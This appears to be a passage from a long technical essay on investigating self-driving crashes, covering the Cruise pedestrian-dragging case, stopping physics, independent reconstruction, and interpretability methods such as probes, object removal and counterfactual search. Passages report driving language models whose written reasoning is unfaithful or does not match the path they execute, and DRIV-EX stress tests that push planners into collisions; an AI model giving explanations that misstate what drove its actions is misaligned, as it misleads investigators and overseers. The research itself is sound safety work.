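Exponent adds that the failure to classify the pedestrian did not affect the robotaxi's behavior after the impact, because the software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person. In Tempe, the software's changing classifications had ruined its predictions. Here the software could have classified her as an unknown object and still made the right stop, if it had located her correctly.

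From the impact onwards, the world model contained a side collision, a move to the edge of the road and a problem with a wheel. This sequence is coherent, but it does not include anyone under the car.

### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

When the pedestrian landed in its lane, the robotaxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second) and was 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) from the point where it hit her. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 5.2 metres per second squared, or 0.53 g, if braking starts at once, by the formula *v*²/(2*d*). A delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 1.6 metres and raises the required deceleration to about 0.7 g. That is hard braking, but an ordinary car can do it on a dry road.

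Exponent calculated that, allowing for brake lag, a brake request 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough to avoid it. Elsewhere, the report gives a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from about this speed, which works out to a deceleration of roughly 0.7 g. Together, these figures imply a lag of about 0.2 seconds. They leave no time for perception, because she landed 0.78 seconds before contact.

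The robotaxi accelerated to 19.1 mph instead of braking. It sent braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before contact and was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. It slowed by half a mile per hour in that quarter of a second, an average deceleration of only 0.09 g. After contact, it decelerated at an average of 0.44 g and took 1.78 seconds to stop.

At the recorded speeds, the robotaxi covered almost exactly 21.5 feet in 0.78 seconds, so that figure is the distance to the eventual point of contact, which may not be where she landed. The calculation assumes that she would have come to rest near that point if the robotaxi had been braking.

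Koopman concludes from Exponent's figures that stopping in time was physically possible. Exponent itself concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but I find no support for this in its figures.

The robotaxi travelled about 23 metres in the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and its own. Stopping from 17.6 mph within that distance takes gentle braking, about 0.14 g.

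Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. These total more than the 2.9 seconds available, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. A driver who began braking 2 seconds after the Nissan's impact could have stopped in time at about 0.45 g, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. Whether a human driver would have hit her therefore depends on the reaction time assumed.

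Koopman also objects to what the robotaxi did earlier. In the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian took to cross its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be clear by the time it arrived. But under California's vehicle code, drivers are supposed to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and no check of the world model would have revealed that problem.

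### How the dragging came to light

Within minutes, there was evidence on the road that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor sent by Cruise saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the vehicle had stopped, and photographed a trail of blood along its path. Anyone with those photographs could have worked out, without data from the vehicle's software, that it had moved after hitting her.

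The vehicle's cameras had recorded the dragging too, but the 14-second video the vehicle transmitted that night ended before the dragging began. A 45-second video from nine cameras, showing the dragging, became available at 2:14 a.m. According to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing, nobody at the company received a notification until 6:28 a.m. By then an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the vehicle had driven on with the pedestrian underneath.

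The outside account was also incomplete. The fire department said that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan, and early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. The vehicle's 14-second video showed that the Nissan had hit her first, and the marks on the road showed how the event ended.

Exponent's work was only partly independent of the vehicle. Its engineers inspected the robotaxi and read the police report, but they did the frame-by-frame analysis with Cruise's data and viewing software. They said they could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. The figure of 21.7 mph for the Nissan's speed is the robotaxi's estimate, and an outside record would have been a useful check on it. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports describe events in the way most favourable to Cruise.

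### Making an independent check

The investigator first aligns the clocks. A street camera, a robotaxi and another car's crash recorder each has its own clock, so the investigator looks for an event that appears in more than one record, such as brake lights coming on. One shared event gives the offset between two clocks, and a later shared event shows whether one runs faster than the other.

The result can be no more precise than the slower record. A camera taking ten frames a second leaves an uncertainty of up to a tenth of a second, during which a car at 18.4 mph travels 0.8 metres. Even careful work can contain larger discrepancies. Koopman noticed that Exponent's figures have the Nissan stopping anywhere from 0.2 seconds before the robotaxi's contact with the pedestrian to 0.4 seconds after.

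Next, the investigator puts all positions into one set of coordinates. For the vehicle's own sensors, the investigator uses each sensor's known position and angle to project the lidar points onto the camera images. If a pedestrian's lidar points fall on her pixels, the data from the two sensors are consistent. An error of one degree in a sensor's angle would shift a pedestrian 25 metres away by 0.44 metres. For a street camera, the investigator measures fixed points in its view, such as kerb corners and lane markings, and uses them to convert its image into road positions.

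Street video can also provide a speed. Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues (2025), in *ForeSpeed*, describe how one commercial program does this. The analyst removes the lens distortion, then selects a rectangle of known size on the road and uses its corners to convert the slanted image into a view from above. The analyst marks where a tyre touches the road in successive frames, with a margin of error in pixels. Speed is distance divided by time, and the relative errors add up:

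Δ*v*/*v* = Δ*d*/*d* + 2Δ*t*/*t*,

where *d* is the distance travelled, *t* the time taken, and Δ*t* the uncertainty in the time of the first and last frames. On a straight path marked only at its two ends, both terms get smaller as the measured stretch gets longer.

The team tried the method in a blind exercise run by the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2023. From only five frames of the car, the team made two measurements of its speed, 82.5 ± 8.5 and 84.4 ± 8.8 km/h. The true speed was 81 km/h, so the measurements were 1.9% and 4.2% too high (the paper gives smaller percentages, which do not match its own speeds). When the first measurement used only the first two frames, its uncertainty was 26 km/h.

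In further tests with six cameras and a pickup truck, the program estimated average speed reliably, but the uncertainty grew sharply when the road ran towards or away from the camera. Iuliani and colleagues work for the company that sells the program. If a street camera had measured the Nissan's speed to within 10%, the range around 21.7 mph would have been 19.5 to 23.9 mph. That could expose a large error in the robotaxi's estimate, but not a small one.

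Drone footage can provide a much better outside record, but few investigators will have it. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), researchers spent a year filming a busy merging section in Nanjing with drones and recorded 50 crashes. Their software located vehicle centres with a mean error of 0.04 metres.

Investigators must also know the error in an outside record before they can treat a disagreement with it as a fault in the vehicle's account. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares tracks released by the robotaxi company Waymo with tracks filmed from the air. The researchers first tested the aerial tracks by going through the raw video and noting when each vehicle's centre passed known points on the road. They then worked out how the errors combine when one position is subtracted from another. If two positions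 have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres each, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. A difference of 0.05 metres between that gap and the vehicle's log could therefore come from measurement error alone.

Another car's crash recorder provides a speed measurement independent of the automated driving system. Such recorders usually calculate speed from the rotation of the wheels, so they are unreliable when a wheel slips or locks. For example, Koopman reads Exponent's graphs of the Cruise crash as showing a front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph during the dragging, when the robotaxi never exceeded 7.7 mph. Investigators therefore compare the recorder with marks on the road and the final positions of the vehicles, which they can survey to within centimetres if nobody has moved the vehicles.

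### Research on reconstruction

Conventional crash investigators often have to infer a vehicle's path from damage and tyre marks. Khattak's research brief *Advancing crash investigation with connected and automated vehicle data* says that automated vehicles' sensors provide trajectories that are usually unavailable. Its survey of police crash investigators also found that they need training and a standard way to retrieve the data.

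*Automated vehicle data pipeline for accident reconstruction* (Beck, Arvin and colleagues, 2023) presents a pipeline that lets accident investigators use a vehicle's data without understanding its perception software. The pipeline turns the raw output of the cameras, lidar, radar, motion sensors and satellite positioning into pictures of the scene. It also runs its own object detector on the images, so investigators can compare a second interpretation with the vehicle's object list.

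The two crashes analysed in depth were simulated. The real data came from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and was used to check distances estimated from single images against lidar from the same recordings. This check measures how well a camera can substitute for lidar, but not the error of a reconstructed crash. Any errors in the lidar would also make the reference distances wrong.

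Haque's (2025) thesis, *AV Sensor Architectures for V2V Crash Reconstruction and Prediction*, also relied on simulation but started from three real crashes (one head-on, one rear-end and one from the side). It compared two sensor arrangements that each included a lidar, one with three radars and five cameras and the other with five radars and two cameras. The error measure combines the distance between estimated and true positions with a penalty for objects the tracker missed. The penalty is important in crash work because a tracker could otherwise score well by placing every car accurately while omitting a pedestrian. The simulator supplies the true positions needed for this calculation, but an investigator working on a real street has to find a substitute for them.

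*TRACER* (2026) reconstructs movements in real crashes from written reports, surveyed scene measurements, maps and crash-recorder data. Its dataset covers 6,217 crashes in the United States, 1,000 of which form the test set. *TRACER* measures its speed error against speeds derived from the crash recorders, so if a recorder was wrong, the incorrect speed would be treated as correct. It also uses the other 5,217 cases as a guide to what usually happens. This will help with common collisions, but it could make the reconstruction of a very unusual one, such as the Cruise crash, too similar to a typical crash.

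Reconstructions from written reports alone are weaker evidence. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, turns crash reports into movements that fit the map and the physical limits of the vehicles. The result is a plausible sequence for simulation and is not presented as a measurement. An investigator who used one to test a vehicle's log could easily be misled, because the vehicle's company may have written the report. Cruise's first two reports to the federal regulator omitted the dragging, so a reconstruction that matched them perfectly would have omitted it too.

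### How independent is the vehicle's own sensor record?

The raw sensor data come from the same vehicle as the world model, usually through the same computers and clocks, and often through the same company. Comparing the two may therefore not be an independent check, depending on the kind of fault.

The sensor record is independent enough of the vehicle's account to show when the software misinterpreted what the sensors captured. The left camera recorded the pedestrian's legs whether or not the software recognised them, and a person watching the video can see them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) emphasises this failure because the information was available to the vehicle during the dragging. Investigators can find such errors by viewing the images or running a different detector on them. They still have to trust that the recording is complete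 and unaltered, which depends more on custody and access than on perception.

A blocked sensor is harder to deal with. The lidar points from the moment of impact contained the pedestrian's raised leg and little else, so even better software would have struggled to place her in front of the robotaxi from those points alone. The cameras helped because they had a different line of sight. If every sensor's view had been blocked, the record would have looked much like a record of an empty road, and only a witness, a street camera or marks on the ground could have revealed that she was there.

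Miscalibration can affect both the sensor record and the world model. If one sensor points in a slightly wrong direction, comparing the camera and lidar may reveal a disagreement but not which is wrong. If both share the error, the comparison will not reveal it. On the morning of the crash, the Cruise robotaxi had generated a request to recalibrate its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensors and ran calibration tests before noon. Exponent found no hardware fault that could have contributed to the crash, and the critical events took place on the other side of the vehicle. However, Exponent relied on maintenance records and other data supplied by Cruise. A surveyed target placed in front of the cameras would have been a more direct test.

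A sensor record also cannot contain what no sensor measured or nobody saved. A remote operator recalled hearing the bumps as the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, but the 45-second video has no sound, so someone who had only the video would miss that clue.

An outside reference can expose a fault that the vehicle's own sensors share with its world model. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) compared lidar and radar tracking of another race car with precise satellite positioning. The tracked positions were consistently off in one direction, and the researchers traced the bias to miscalibrated sensors. But the tracking software also got its own car's position from that car's satellite receiver. An error in that receiver could have shifted the tracked positions and the reference together, and the comparison would have missed it.

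## The view that a learned driving policy can be explained by probing it afterwards

The Tempe log recorded an object class and a predicted path for Elaine Herzberg because Uber's engineers had built separate modules that produced them. An end-to-end policy may have no object list to read back or compare with the sensor record.

Investigators who have the network and its inputs can still run experiments on it. They can score parts of the image by their influence on the path, erase an object and run the network again, search for the smallest change to the scene that would alter the decision, or train a small decoder to estimate positions from the activations. People who hold this view think these experiments can recover much of what a log would have contained.

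### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours a camera image according to how strongly each part of it influences the output. The investigator picks a single number that the network produced, such as the planned deceleration *f*. Software calculates the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for every pixel *x*ᵢ, which is the rate at which *f* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, so making a map takes little computation. Adding up the sizes of the derivatives inside an object's outline gives a score for the object.

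*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes such maps as local explanations, meaning each one concerns a single decision. This suits a crash investigation, but a map reveals little about what the network computed. If the map for Molly's collision is bright where she stands, small changes to her pixels would have changed the planned deceleration. But the map would look the same whether the network represented her as a pedestrian, a post or a shadow.

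Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, make the same objection and add that a map tends to highlight only the most prominent influence, although driving decisions usually depend on several. They instead apply attribution to features inside the network. They use existing planners that generate candidate paths and give each path separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They keep the planner's weights fixed and train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the scoring. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, and they name it by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

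The estimated influence of feature *i* on score *h* is

α = (∂*f*ₕ/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is the feature's activation in this scene and *z̄*ᵢ its average over the dataset. To take invented numbers, a feature named "red light ahead" might have an activation of 3.0 against an average of 0.5. If the derivative of the traffic-light score for driving on is −0.2, the feature lowered that score by about 0.5. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore take the features with the largest estimates, set each one to its average and run the scoring again. If the score for driving on rises by 0.5, the estimate was right. If it rises by 0.1, the derivative was misleading.

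They report that suppressing features associated with errors improved collision avoidance, lane-keeping within the drivable area and obedience to traffic lights, without retraining. This is better evidence than a map because they changed something inside the planner and measured the result. However, people still name the features by looking at pictures and deciding what the pictures have in common.

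### Removing one object at a time

Erasing an object from the image is a more direct test of whether it mattered. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied their version of this test, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, to Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the Nvidia family that Bolt has chosen for its robotaxis. They used scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. From each scene they took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects, and they kept 210 frames, each with 6 to 32 objects. One program found the objects and another traced their outlines. An image generator then painted over one object at a time with plausible background, producing 3,062 edited images.

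Alpamayo 1 produces several randomly sampled paths for each image, so the researchers averaged the paths before comparing them. If *p̄*ₜ is the mean position at step *t* of *T* steps, the average deviation is

AD = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p̄*ₜ(edited) − *p̄*ₜ(original)‖.

The final deviation is the same distance at the last step only.

| Object removed | Number | Average deviation (m) | Final deviation (m) |
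|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 1.42 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

Larger objects tended to matter more, but traffic lights were an exception, as they mattered despite occupying few pixels. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

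These averages are sensible, but an investigator needs to know about one object in one scene, and the method is much less reliable at that level. Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by their deviation. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. The second figure is well above chance, since random rankings in a scene with 15 objects, which is about the average, would keep a top-three object in the top three through two further runs only 4% of the time. But most of the top-three objects still change with the seed, so the method can't be used to identify the cause of a crash.

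More samples for each image would help. An investigator should also run the unedited image many times, because any differences between the paths from those runs are noise. If removing an object moves the path no further than the noise does, the test has not shown that the object mattered.

Noise may also explain some of the stranger results. A tennis racket ranked first in one scene, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the vehicle's path. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model responds more to the scene as a whole than to separate objects, partly because 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. This is weak evidence for any account of what the model relies on, since about half would do so if the shifts were unrelated to the human's path.

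The test conditions were also unlike driving, because the researchers blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. Removing an object from the image has known limitations too. A second red light can keep the vehicle stationary when the first is gone, and the edit can leave unnatural traces.

When the removal test is run on a vision-language-action model, it should measure the change in the path and not just the change in the written reasoning, because the path determines whether the vehicle hits someone. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from the inputs of three such models, two of them versions of Alpamayo. The new reasoning never continued to cite the missing object, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the reasoning described.

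### Searching for the smallest change

In a removal test, the investigator chooses the change and measures the effect. For a counterfactual explanation, the investigator instead specifies a different decision, such as braking where the vehicle drove on, and software searches for the smallest change to the scene that would produce that decision.

The early versions edited photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* describes STEEX, which changed how things in a scene looked while keeping the layout, and its successor *OCTET* (2023), which could also move individual objects. OCTET was applied to networks that determined which actions were open to the vehicle. For a network that determined whether the vehicle could go left, it would produce an edited street scene that changed the output. These networks selected from a few actions and did not plan a path.

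Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, applied the idea to a planner built on a language model. The planner, LC-LLM, receives a written description of a motorway scene and outputs a lane-change decision with a planned path. If *x*° is the original description, DRIV-EX looks for a description *x* that solves

minimise *c*(*x*°, *x*), subject to *y*\* being the planner's most probable decision given *x*,

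where *y*\* is the decision the investigator has specified and the cost *c* is low when *x* is fluent and close to the original.

Searching over words is hard because a word cannot be changed gradually. But a language model represents each word or part of a word as a vector, which can be adjusted in small steps. DRIV-EX moves these vectors in the direction that makes the specified decision more probable. The adjusted vectors alone usually correspond to garbled text, so a language model rewrites the description, favouring words close to both the adjusted vectors and the original. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX returns the version closest to the original among those that changed the decision.

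In Cardiel and colleagues' example, the planner's vehicle is in the right-hand lane with a truck 96 metres ahead and a car close behind on the left. The planner stays in its lane. When the description is changed to put the car ahead on the left, the planner moves left and collides. So the decision to stay in lane depended on the car's position, and the planner has a fault that its safe behaviour in the original scene would not have revealed.

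The main experiment used scenes in which the recorded driver's manoeuvre risked a collision but the planner had chosen a safe one. DRIV-EX searched for small changes to the scene description that would make the planner choose the dangerous manoeuvre. The table compares it with PEZ, an older search method that the researchers adapted to the task. "Full success" means the new description also met the criteria for fluency and similarity, and the new plan led to a collision.

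| Language model in the planner | DRIV-EX: decision changed | DRIV-EX: full success | PEZ: decision changed | PEZ: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 97.3% | 37.3% |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 61.2% | 98.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 58.9% | 22.2% | 94.4% | 23.3% |

DRIV-EX changes the decision less often than PEZ but produces more usable explanations with two of the three language models. With Llama 3, it failed to change the decision in 36% of cases, although, judging by PEZ's figures, a change was nearly always possible. An investigator therefore can't treat a failed search as evidence that the planner would have done the same thing in every similar scene.

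Which change counts as smallest also depends on the measure. DRIV-EX measures closeness between texts, and a change from 95 to 135 km/h may alter a single word while describing very different traffic. A search that minimised physical differences might return another explanation for the same decision, and both would be true of the planner. The larger limitation for crash work is that LC-LLM starts from a finished description of the scene. DRIV-EX therefore can't find errors in turning images into objects, the step that the account of the Tempe crash left unexplained.

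### Reading positions out of the activations

Attribution, removal and counterfactual search all relate the network's input to its output. A probe is meant to test whether the network contains a readable world model, which those methods leave open.

A probe is a small decoder trained on the activations of a finished network. The investigator runs the network on thousands of scenes for which the right answer is known, such as the position of every nearby car, and saves the activation vector *h* at one layer. A linear probe then estimates the probability of each possible label *l* as

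*P*(*l* | *h*) = exp(*w*ₗ·*h* + *b*ₗ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ).

Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and constants *b*, not the driving network. The investigator then tests the probe on scenes it was not trained on. For a quantity such as distance, the probe can be even simpler, estimating it as *w*·*h* + *b*.

Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large decoder could work out a car's position from the activations by itself, much as an object detector does from pixels, and its success would reveal little about the network. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on image classifiers. In 2023, researchers used probes to find the state of the board in the activations of a network trained to play Othello. *Probing Visual Concepts* applies probes throughout several small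 driving models, from the image-processing layers to the language layers, whereas earlier work had examined only single components.

Even a linear probe can score well by memorising its training data. A control task measures how much it does so. The researcher gives each vehicle in the recordings a random label, which stays the same in every frame, and trains an identical probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Scores of 90% on real positions and 85% on random labels give very little evidence that the activations encode position. If the score on random labels is 20% instead, the positions are probably present in the activations in an orderly form.

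In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a different control. They trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input and subtracted its score. They studied a model trained to imitate recorded drivers, a second trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, which predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. All three receive positions and speeds as numbers instead of camera images, so the probes test whether a network had computed where a car would go, but can't show whether it had detected the car. The computed path corresponds to the column of predicted paths in the Tempe log.

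The researchers divided a 100-metre square around the vehicle into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell each car would occupy one to four seconds later. They scored the probes by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives every cell equal weight. For the imitation model trained on 80,000 scenes, the probe on the activations scored higher than the probe on the raw input, by 0.061 at one second and 0.016 at four seconds. The absolute score stayed below 0.10 for other cars but was above 0.50 for the vehicle's own future position.

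A linear probe could therefore extract a plan from the activations, but only a weak forecast of the surrounding traffic. A more complex decoder might find more. The cells are also coarse, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. Each is 12.5 metres wide, so a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about nine seconds to cross one. A probe this coarse could not have shown whether a network predicted that Molly would step into the lane.

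Jeon and colleagues also applied the same probes to simulated collisions, comparing the output before impact with its average over whole drives. For the imitation model, the signal near the vehicle was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before the collision, and became concentrated only in the last second. One second before impact, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second is 10 metres away and needs about 13 metres to stop. If this held for a real crash, it would show that the network detected the danger too late, which is the same kind of finding as the Tempe log gave. The model trained by trial and error collided so rarely that its results are patchy, although the pattern looks similar.

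### Whether the planner uses what a probe finds

A probe can recover information that had no influence on the decision. Suppose a late layer determines the braking as *v*·*h*, and a probe estimates a pedestrian's position from the same activations as *w*·*h*. If *v* and *w* are at right angles, adding any nonzero multiple of *w* to *h* changes the probe's estimate but not the braking. The information might be left over from an earlier layer, or useful for some other output. This is like the invented case of the stalled link, in which the log held a correct entry for Molly that never reached the planner.

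*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a neural network trained on rides through a street network, not a driving policy. It reports that the current intersection could be identified from the activations at layer 18 with 99.7% accuracy. To move the ride to a different intersection, however, the researchers edited the activations at layer 11, and they compared the results with edits towards a random intersection. A likely reason for the difference in layers is that by layer 18 the network has already used the position to choose the next move, so a change there comes too late. An investigator who relied on the layer where the position can be read most accurately could recover the correct position and still look for the cause of the decision in the wrong layer.

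Testing whether the policy uses the information a probe finds therefore requires changing the activations. Jeon and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weight vector for a chosen cell to the features of one nearby car, as if the network had predicted that the car would go there. They then used a second probe, trained on the vehicle's own future position, to see whether the vehicle's plan had changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. The imitation model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where that was the sensible response, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where speeding up was.

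This is fair evidence that forecasts of other cars influence the plan, and it goes further than probing alone. But the experiment measures its outcome with a probe and never shows the vehicle driving differently. The researchers also chose and labelled the cases by hand. In one of their examples, an edit towards a random cell made the plan zigzag, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

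A probe can also make the opposite error and miss an object that influences the path. Panda and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's activations before and after each removal. In about 17% of cases, the removal barely changed the final element that the language model passes to the part generating the path, yet the path changed substantially. A probe at that point would have found almost nothing. The researchers also tried to read object names by converting activations into the model's own vocabulary, found no coherent signal, and concluded that the model does not represent object identity in a word-like way. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because it rules out only one ready-made decoder. A trained probe might still find an object's class in a direction unrelated to the vocabulary.

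### Features that nobody specified in advance

A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation because they are trained without labels, and the researcher interprets the features afterwards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained them on a planner they had built for the purpose. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the vehicle's past motion and a route instruction (straight on, left or right). From these it generates 50 candidate paths and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

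Grouping features that tended to be active together produced four clusters, which matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The route instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so this match need not reveal a hidden intention. Two of the clusters separated slow from fast driving, and speed is also an input.

The researchers' follow-up is more informative. They fed 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories, and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33%, which is the part a crash investigator mostly wants to know about. The other 67% came from the route and past motion, without any contribution from the image.

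To isolate the effect of the image, they edited it and left the other inputs unchanged. Turning a green light red shifted a small set of features and changed the selected path from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign shifted different features and shortened the path. They then amplified such features without changing the image and checked whether the planned braking changed in the expected direction. It did in 61% of the interventions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between how strongly a feature responded to an edit and how strongly it affected braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other.

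A feature that responds to red lights is a poor guide to what makes this planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment moderate, but it seems weaker than that. They also tested the planner only on recordings, where changing the plan doesn't change the next image. An investigator who found the "red light" feature active before a crash could reasonably say that the network had registered something about the light. To say that the vehicle stopped because of it, the investigator would also have to change that feature in the same scene and check the result.

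### Explaining conduct without opening the network

A researcher can build a policy graph without access to the network. The researcher converts each moment of a recording into a short description, such as "pedestrian ahead, moving at normal speed", and counts how often each action and next description follow it. Each description becomes a node, and the counts give the probability *P*(*a*, *s*′ | *s*) that the vehicle in situation *s* takes action *a* and arrives in situation *s*′.

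An intention-aware policy graph adds goals. The researcher specifies a result that the vehicle might be trying to bring about, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and calculates the probability of reaching it from every node:

*I*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *s*′ | *s*) × *I*(*s*′), with *I* = 1 where the goal has been achieved.

In an invented example, a vehicle with a pedestrian ahead brakes in 80 out of 100 cases, and after braking it stops 90% of the time. In the other 20 cases it continues, and then stops 10% of the time. The probability of stopping is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the researcher has set the threshold at 0.7, they use the graph to attribute to the vehicle an intention to stop, and give that intention as the reason it braked.

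*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the technique to nuScenes. The result is easy to understand, and anyone with enough recordings of a vehicle can produce one. It could show, for example, that a vehicle which drove on towards Molly had braked in nearly all similar situations. Investigators would then at least know to look for something unusual in this one.

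The graph leaves out everything between the street and the action. Two networks that behave alike would have the same graph, even if one responds to pedestrians and the other to the crosswalk markings that usually accompany them. The researcher supplies the descriptions, so the graph may refer to a pedestrian whom the software never detected. The probabilities for rare situations, including crashes, are based on few examples. Humans also drove the nuScenes cars, and a method that explains their driving as readily as a computer's describes behaviour and cannot identify a fault in software.

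### The answer to the charge of rationalisation

Critics of post-hoc explanation compare it to a person who acts first and thinks of a respectable reason later. Those who favour probing reply that an experiment, unlike a story, can contradict them. For example, the claim that a vehicle braked for a cyclist becomes doubtful if the planned path stays the same when the cyclist is erased. Cardiel and colleagues use this argument to favour counterfactuals over a language model's written reasoning, which they regard as often unfaithful. The argument supports methods that change something and measure the result. It gives much weaker support to attribution maps, probes without an intervention and policy graphs, because they don't change anything.

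They also reply that these methods don't require redesigning the software. Motzkus and Bernhard worked on planners that other people had designed, and Panda and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1 without retraining it. Rebuilding a manufacturer's software to output reasons may make future crashes easier to explain, but after a collision investigators have to explain the network that was in the vehicle. If that network is an end-to-end policy with no object list, experiments of this kind may be the only method available to them.

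Removal requires the exact version of the network and the images it received. Probes and gradient methods also require the network's internal weights, which usually only the developer has. The experiments described here used research planners and openly available models on recorded or simulated scenes, so the methods' performance on a real collision is unknown. A good trial would use a vehicle whose software already logs an object list. One team would receive the network and the sensor record but not the list, and try to recover what the vehicle had registered and when. Comparing the team's answer with the log would show how far these methods can be trusted on vehicles that have no list.

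## The view that the system should be built to show its reasons

Probing, object removal and counterfactual search all start with a finished network that nobody designed to be explained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, engineers should instead design the model from the start so that people can follow it. She thinks explaining black boxes afterwards tends to prolong bad practice.

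She argues against such explanations on logical grounds. Let *f* be the network in the vehicle and *g* a simpler model offered as an explanation of it. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the company could drive the vehicle with *g* and would not need *f*. If *g* is a real simplification, it must differ from *f* on some inputs, and there the explanation is wrong about the network. If the two agree on 99% of decisions, a planner that makes ten decisions a second would depart from its explanation about once every ten seconds. They probably differ more often in the unusual scenes where crashes tend to happen, because whoever fitted *g* had the fewest examples of those scenes.

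Rudin's argument works well against a model meant to stand in for the whole network, but it has less force against a claim about one decision. "The vehicle braked because of the cyclist" can be true without reproducing anything else the network does, and a removal test can check it. Outside explanations can therefore be true, but Rudin's argument does mean that nobody can tell which ones are true just by reading them.

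*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and defines the term to include any model that a company keeps secret. Under that definition, a driving system that its engineers can understand is still a black box to everyone else if the company keeps it secret. Uber's rules for predicting paths were simple enough to state in a sentence or two, but an outsider could not have applied them to the Tempe crash until the NTSB published them.

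### The cost in performance

The usual objection is that a readable model drives less well. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and in the first two a model may need only a few named facts about a person. A driving network receives millions of pixel values many times a second, and any readable step between the pixels and the path discards some of the information in the pixels. An object list might record Molly as a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second but omit the ball rolling ahead of her, which a network working directly from the images could have used. Generating words also takes time, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels a metre in a tenth of a second.

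Published comparisons do not show that building a system to show its reasons makes it drive much worse. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports that adding CW-Net to an existing planner changed its driving scores by less than 1%. But CW-Net learned to imitate that planner, which was mediocre. When the planner started from a standstill, only 81% of its simulated drives were free of collisions. Adding a readable layer to a better planner might still worsen its driving.

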